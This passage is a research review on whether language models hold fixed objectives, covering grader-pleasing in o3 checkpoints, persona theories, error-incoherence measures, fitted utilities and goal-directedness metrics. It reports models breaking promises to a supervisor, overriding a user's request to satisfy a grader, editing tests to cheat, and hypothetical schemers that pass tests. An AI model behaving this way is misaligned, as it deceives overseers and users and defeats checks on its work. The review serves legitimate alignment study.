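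On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while preferences between the other parties changed much less. This is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that later checkpoints absorb documents better, because better absorption should have affected preferences between every pair of parties.

A further test involved honesty. To get access to a coding task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other version reversed this. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

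| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A model that followed OpenAI's leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. The late checkpoint had also broken its promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave similar results.

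In two of the four main sets of coding tasks, the increase was small or uncertain for some pairs. All the o3 results come from a single training run, and vigji found no such effect in Olmo 3.

Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b before and after Redwood Research trained it in a setting where it learned to cheat by editing the tests. For one feature of coding style, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points before this training and 86 after. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the model seems to have learned something broader than that way of cheating.

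### A fixed objective or a learned habit?

The o3 results pass part of the test for a fixed objective. Changing a belief about the grader changed how the late checkpoint wrote code and whether it kept its promise, so a habit specific to one kind of code can't explain both changes. But the researchers changed only what the model believed the grader would reward. They didn't locate the tendency to please the grader inside o3 or replace it with another goal.

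Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, and that steering against that representation changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training. This shows that the representation affects the model's behavior in training, but not that it would do so when there is no sign of a grader.

The tendency to satisfy a grader can sometimes override instructions. In one case, a user asked for an odd number, but information attached to the request showed a grader would reward an even one. A late o3 checkpoint decided to satisfy the grader. In tests designed to reveal this behavior, the early and late checkpoints acted to satisfy the grader in 39% to 42% of runs. A model whose objective stayed fixed across instructions should have done so more often, unless it frequently failed to work out what the grader would reward.

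Højmark and colleagues say a model may seek reward in some contexts and not others. In ordinary conversation it might rely on simple rules about pleasing users, and reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its RL training. The safest description of the o3 checkpoints is that they have a fairly general habit of recalling what the grader rewards and doing that.

The method also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to its parameters. The second kind of model, a schemer, could have a real objective that appears nowhere in the documents.

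### Goals that belong to a character

All these tests are meant to find a network's objective, but a language model can write as a detective on one page and a murderer on the next. In *Simulators* (2022), janus argues that we should distinguish the network from the characters it produces. A network trained to predict text can simulate agents with any goals, as long as they aren't more capable than it is. If the scene changes, the character and its goals disappear, and the network can just as easily write one with opposite goals.

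Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a game of twenty questions with a model. A person asks the model to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, and then gives up. The model names an object that fits all its answers. If the person regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well, so it never settled on one. Shanahan and colleagues think a model's character is also partly undecided, and that the conversation gradually narrows it down. They conclude that it is "role-play all the way down" and that the underlying network has no goals.

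Their argument concerns models trained only to predict text, but companies then train these models further to act as assistants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), the latest major statement of the character view, proposes that this further training selects and refines one character, the Assistant. On this view, we can predict much of what the model does from the Assistant's traits and goals. Those goals could be quite stable if the model produced the same character in every conversation.

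This account makes sense of some odd results. Models trained to write insecure code that the prompt didn't ask for may also start to express a desire to harm people. This doesn't happen when the training prompts ask for insecure code. The two kinds of training suggest different characters, because someone who secretly inserts security flaws is probably malicious, while someone who does so on request is following instructions.

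The character view also gives a reason to distrust what models write about their goals. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips". This is a stock example from stories about dangerous AI, and the model's training is unlikely to have rewarded it. The model probably wrote a goal that suited the character.

One objection is that the distinction between role play and the real thing may not matter in practice, because an email that a model sends while playing a villain has the same effect as one from a real villain. Shanahan and colleagues accept that the distinction starts to look "a little moot" once a model can act on the world. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) adds that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory could narrow the gap.

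A network could also have goals that don't belong to any character. Suppose a company trains a model to keep users engaged. The network might learn to switch to whichever character holds a user's attention, even if none of the characters cares about engagement. Marks and colleagues call this the router view. It lies between the view that the network merely runs the Assistant, as an operating system runs a program, and the view that an alien agent plays the Assistant for its own purposes.

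The evidence for a fixed objective inside trained models is mixed. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a cat poem without the usual chat format, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file. If an agent with its own goals were behind the Assistant, we might expect signs of it in text like this.

However, Marks and colleagues also found the Assistant's preferences in text that wasn't the Assistant's to write. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flipped a coin to choose Claude's task. Heads meant a simple probability problem, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. Claude continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In 50 variations of this test, Claude generally favored the outcome that led to its preferred task, while the version without assistant training usually gave the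 two outcomes about equal chances. Either the Assistant's preferences had spread to the rest of the network's predictions, or they were never confined to the Assistant character.

More RL could also make the character view less accurate. Networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from RL alone, without any human characters to imitate. Marks and colleagues therefore expect that much more RL could produce goals that don't come from a character, although they saw no clear sign of this in 2025.

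The view that a model's goals belong to the character it is writing, not to the network, is hard to test because almost any goal could belong to some character. Even o3's attention to its grader could belong to an Assistant who resembles a student studying only for the exam. Researchers could check by having the same network write as other characters who have no reason to care about the grader. If those characters' choices still followed the grader's preferences, the objective would probably belong to the network rather than the Assistant.

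## Measuring coherence from behavior alone

Few people can examine the activations of a commercial language model, but anyone can give it the same task many times and compare the results. If a model had a fixed objective that differed from its instructions, its mistakes should tend to lead to the same outcome, so mistakes that have a different outcome each time would need another explanation.

### Consistent and scattered errors

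Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the "hot mess theory", which predicts that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. In a small survey, one group of researchers ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and machine learning models by intelligence. Another group ranked them by coherence, which included how well a single fixed utility function would explain their behavior. Within each category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. However, the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein warned that clever animals might seem incoherent only because we understand fewer of their actions.

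Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these opinions with a measurement. They gave models the same task repeatedly and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}, \qquad \text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how far individual attempts scatter around that average. To calculate error-incoherence for a set of tasks, the researchers divide the total variance by the total error. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an error-incoherence of 0. The value approaches 1 when the average of many attempts is almost exactly right.

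Error-incoherence can rise while a model improves in every respect, as in this invented example:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Stronger model | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.8 |

The stronger model has a tenth of the weaker model's error, and its answers also vary less. Its error-incoherence is higher only because its bias fell faster than its variance.

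If a program passes a test with probability p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence is p. Suppose an agent's code always passes one test and always fails another. Its average pass rate is 50% and its error-incoherence is 0. If it passes each test half the time, its average pass rate is the same but its error-incoherence is 0.5.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

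Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, bug fixes in real software projects, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. They collected at least 30 attempts at each task.

Error-incoherence rose as the models wrote more reasoning and took more actions. In one example, which the researchers chose for its unusually high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected. A model with a fixed objective of staying switched on should have answered more consistently, whether it admitted the objective or hid it.

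Models make more mistakes on harder tasks, and some critics said this made the result about length trivial. But mistakes don't have to become more scattered as they become more frequent. If a test becomes so hard that the model always fails it, that test contributes only bias.

Difficulty could still explain the trend, since models reason longer about harder questions. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same question. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although accuracy was about the same.

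One critic argued that this comparison still doesn't isolate an effect of length. On many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the answers, while a long one could support any of them, so longer attempts would scatter more regardless of which model wrote them. The cause could also run the other way, because a model whose early reasoning points to several answers may write more before giving one. Both explanations fit the paper's finding that error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets. Long reasoning is solidly correlated with scattered errors, but the reasoning itself may not cause the scatter.

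The results on model size are much less consistent. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence rose with size, but the trend was noisy. Critics complained that the paper's abstract emphasized the increases, even though error-incoherence stayed level or fell in most of the experiments on size. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, since two of the three settings showed a clear increase. But one of those two was the 2023 survey, and the other used small networks that the researchers trained for the purpose. The evidence from language models themselves is mixed. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship with intelligence "inconsistent" and describe the result about long tasks as their most robust.

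Averaging several attempts lowers error-incoherence. With o4-mini on the science questions, variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts averaged, while bias stayed the same. Averaging 16 attempts by the stronger model in the table would reduce its variance from 0.004 to 0.00025 and its error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.2, without changing its goals, if it has any. An agent that acts in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo the first one and try again.

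### Training networks to imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also wanted to know whether a network learns the right target before or after it learns to pursue a target reliably. They wrote a program that moves a point downhill, in small steps of fixed length, toward the minimum of

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{2}(x-b)^T A\,(x-b)$$

Here x is a point with four coordinates, b is the minimum, and A makes the slope much steeper in some directions than in others. The researchers trained transformers with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict the program's next step from the current point. Then they let each network take 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

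Larger networks ended closer to the minimum. Their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that networks learn the correct objective faster than they learn to carry out long sequences of steps reliably.

This experiment probably can't support a conclusion about objectives. Every training example led toward the same kind of minimum, so there was no second goal for the networks to learn by mistake, as there was in the maze with red doors. Critics also pointed out that the small networks were biased because they lacked ability, not because they competently pursued the wrong target. And a network that predicts one downhill step from the current point doesn't need to search or represent the minimum. It could learn a direct mapping from points to steps, whereas the regression networks had to fit a new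 rule for each prompt.

The variance in this experiment also has a different meaning, because it is between starting points rather than between repeated attempts. The networks always chose their most likely output, so each would take the same path if it started again from the same point.

Hägele and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect scattered errors. A language model is a dynamical system, which means that each state leads to the next by some rule. Among all such systems, those that optimize a fixed loss have "measure zero". A randomly chosen dynamical system therefore has zero probability of being an optimizer, just as a random point in a square has zero probability of lying exactly on a given line.

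Critics answered that systems writing grammatical English or doing arithmetic also have measure zero, yet training produces them. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said this was his point, because almost every useful property takes hard work to instill. But then his argument gives no reason to think that optimization is harder to instill than grammar. Like the counting arguments about schemers, it describes what we would get by picking a system at random, which is not how training works.

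### What scattered errors say about goals

Hägele and colleagues present their results as evidence that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. Their critics mostly accepted the measurements but disputed this inference.

One critic imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asked why its high error-incoherence should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would be safer because, if it pursued a goal it wasn't trained to pursue, that goal would differ between copies of the model and over time.

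The reply works only if the tests cover the situations where a wrong goal would matter. The maze planner that heads for the top-right corner instead of the flag makes no errors while the flag stays in that corner. If it stumbled occasionally, its error-incoherence would be high, since the stumbles would be its only errors. If someone then moved the flag, nearly all its error would be bias. Sohl-Dickstein is right that a model that consistently schemes would produce bias, but only once it acted on its scheme. A schemer that behaved well in tests would look like a well-intentioned model with a few random faults.

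A model can be biased without having a wrong goal. It may give the same wrong answer every time because it lacks a piece of knowledge, or because it is broken and ignores its input. The measure also needs a task with a known right answer. For example, a perfect rock-paper-scissors player varies their moves on purpose, and there is no single correct move to compare them with.

Another critic argued that scattered errors have at least three causes. An agent may lose track of an important instruction thousands of tokens after reading it. It may fail to look for information it could have found with one question or command. Or it may have all the information and still choose badly because its values are wrong. The critic suggested repeating the failed tasks with the instruction inserted again just before the decision, and then with a prompt to check for missing information. Errors that survived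 both changes would point to the model's values. This seems a good experiment, since an agent that forgets an instruction can look as erratic as one with no stable goal. The critic predicted that lost instructions would cause most of the scattered errors, particularly in long tasks, but offered no data.

A system also does not have to be very coherent to be dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein noted in 2023 that a system's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while that fraction falls from 80% to 40%, effectiveness rises from 8 to 40. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suggests asking how much influence a system has on its environment instead of how coherent it is.

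One author has since said that "coherence" caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been more precise. The paper also acknowledges that a model that perfectly learns a wrong training objective will be consistently biased relative to what its makers intended. Hägele and colleagues worry that this bias could come to dominate as models improve. Their benchmarks left little room for it, because they defined success as giving the right answer or passing the software tests. If a model passed the tests by cheating, the measure would record no error.

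### Staying on task

The models in these experiments are now old, and newer agents can finish much longer tasks. The research nonprofit METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, from August 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update found that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

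Hägele and colleagues argue that variance accumulates over a long task unless something corrects it. An agent with a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake it never recovers from would finish a 100-step task 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. Agents that complete week-long tasks must therefore make very few such mistakes, probably because they notice and fix most of their errors. This is good evidence that models can keep working toward one outcome for a long time. It doesn't contradict the hot mess results, which describe only failed attempts.

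METR's data also allow a rough check on those failures. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, the pass-or-fail formula gives an error-incoherence of about 17%, and no other success rate for those tasks would raise it above 18%. By this measure, most of GPT-5's error on these tasks was bias. It probably failed a third of them every time because it couldn't do them, not because it was pursuing a wrong goal. It may also have failed in a different way each time, which a pass-or-fail score wouldn't show.

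Time horizons probably overstate how long agents can stay on task in ordinary work. METR measures them on self-contained tasks whose results a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR had models design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful. Tenfold increases in task length also vary in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

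The person who sets a task also supplies its goal, so a long time horizon shows that a model can keep pursuing someone else's objective. Finding out whether the model has preferences of its own requires a different test.

### Utilities fitted to choices

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for such preferences in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They described pairs of outcomes to a model, such as receiving a sum of money or saving a certain number of lives, and asked which it would prefer. They repeated each question with the options in the opposite order, because models sometimes favor whichever comes first. Then they fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ and some random variation σ:

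$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Φ turns the difference in utility into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The utility theorem gives the conditions under which a utility function exists for a set of preferences, but the researchers could measure how well one fitted.

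More capable models had more decisive preferences, and a single set of utilities matched more of their choices. They also had fewer circular preferences. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but in the largest models the rate fell below 1%. When the researchers offered gambles, the larger models' choices also came closer to maximizing expected utility. The hot mess theory would lead us to expect the opposite, although these results concern stated preferences rather than errors.

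Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued human lives differently depending on the person's country. Critics questioned whether these were really preferences, since they shift with the framing of the question. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that preferences measured by such surveys were unstable across formats, and that small changes in method could change the results considerably. Forcing a choice matters because a model that doesn't care about nationality still has to pick someone, and any slight association with a country's name could tip the choice every time. The fitted utilities would then be consistent without reflecting anything the model would act on.

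A model can be consistent within one question format and still be inconsistent between formats. If it rated each outcome in much the same way whenever it saw a certain kind of question, its preferences would contain few cycles. Those ratings would count as a fixed objective only if they also stayed stable when the questions were reworded and guided the model's actions in tasks where nobody asks what it prefers. Mazeika and colleagues found that probes could predict the fitted utilities from activations, particularly in larger models, but a probe can't show that anything else in the model uses those utilities.

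The results provide even less evidence about search, because a model could fit a utility function perfectly by storing a rating for every outcome and comparing only the ratings of the two options in the prompt.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behavior

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott and colleagues start from the idea that an agent is directed toward a goal to the extent that the goal helps us predict what it does. For one choice among |A| actions, their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is

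$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right], \qquad \pi_\beta(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\, U(s,a)}$$

Here π is the agent's actual behavior and U is the goal being tested. The formula for π_β describes an imaginary agent that pursues U. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more reliably. The score is how much better the best-fitting imaginary agent predicts the real one than random guessing would. "Maximum entropy" means the imaginary agent is as random as possible for its level of success, so the prediction requires no assumptions about the real agent beyond the goal.

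Suppose an animal can go through a left or a right door, and a light shows which one has food behind it. The food is equally often on each side. With logarithms to base 2, the scores are in bits:

| Behavior | Score for the goal "get food" | Score for the goal "go left" |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the door with food | 1 | 0 |
| Takes the door with food 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0 |
| Chooses at random | 0 | 0 |
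| Always goes left | 0 | 1 |

The figure of 0.53 is 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 1. An animal that always goes left gets food half the time, but the goal of getting food doesn't help us predict its choices, so its score for that goal is zero.

The last row also shows a weakness of the measure. An animal that always goes left might want to be on the left, or it might have a broken leg that makes it veer. If any utility function is allowed, every agent that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, because a trivial utility function can reward exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing in advance which outcomes the goal may refer to, such as food. An agent also scores zero for any outcome its actions can't affect. The score therefore depends on which possible goals the researcher lists, and testing those won't reveal a goal that nobody thought of.

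By design, the measure depends only on the agent's behavior, so a lookup table would get the same score as a planner that made the same moves.

### Comparing achievement with ability

A low score for a goal may mean that the agent doesn't pursue it or that it can't reach it. Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They measured a model's skill at each part of a task, then calculated how well it would do on the whole task if it used those skills fully. They treat a shortfall from that prediction as evidence that the model isn't fully goal-directed.

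In one of their settings, a model works with blocks whose heights it can learn only by taking noisy measurements. Suppose a model measures each block many times and averages the results when asked only to estimate heights, but measures each block just once when asked to build the tallest tower it can. If its skills would allow a tower of 100 centimeters, careless building would produce 60, and the model reaches 80, it has achieved half of the improvement over careless building that its skills allow. The model can evidently measure carefully, so a lack of that skill doesn't explain the shortfall.

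Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that most weren't fully goal-directed by this standard. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent from task to task and differed from its overall performance. Prompts urging the models to try hard made only a moderate difference.

This is a better measure of whether a model pursues a goal than its success rate, but it assumes the researchers have measured every skill that matters. Combining skills is itself a skill, so a model might measure blocks well in isolation but skip this step when it also has to plan a tower. This is close to the critic's explanation of scattered errors in long tasks. The test also covers only goals in the prompt. A model that used all its skills for every user would get a perfect score even if it had no objective that lasted beyond the conversation.

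### What behavior can show about search

An agent's behavior can rule out some explanations of how the agent produces it. A table could hold a route for every layout of the four-by-four maze, but a ten-by-ten maze with 98 squares that can each be open or blocked has about 3 × 10²⁹ layouts, too many for any network to store separately. An agent that finds short routes through random mazes of that size must be working them out from the layout, though not necessarily by comparing routes.

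Better results with extra thinking time, like the Sokoban agent's, are only weak evidence of search, because a slow chain of heuristics could benefit too.

Scattered errors are not evidence against search. A reasoning model may start from a different idea on each attempt, explore several continuations, and choose the best one it finds. Its wrong answers would vary widely even though it searched every time. The agents that ran past the coin failed consistently, but a simple heuristic could explain that without search.

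Behavior is more informative about whether an objective persists. If a model's choices reverse when someone rewords the question, that is evidence against a fixed preference between those outcomes. If the same unrequested outcome keeps appearing across different tasks and prompts, as with the o3 checkpoints that kept siding with the grader, a persistent objective becomes more likely. Even then, a researcher would have to look inside the model to learn whether it had compared alternatives before producing that outcome.
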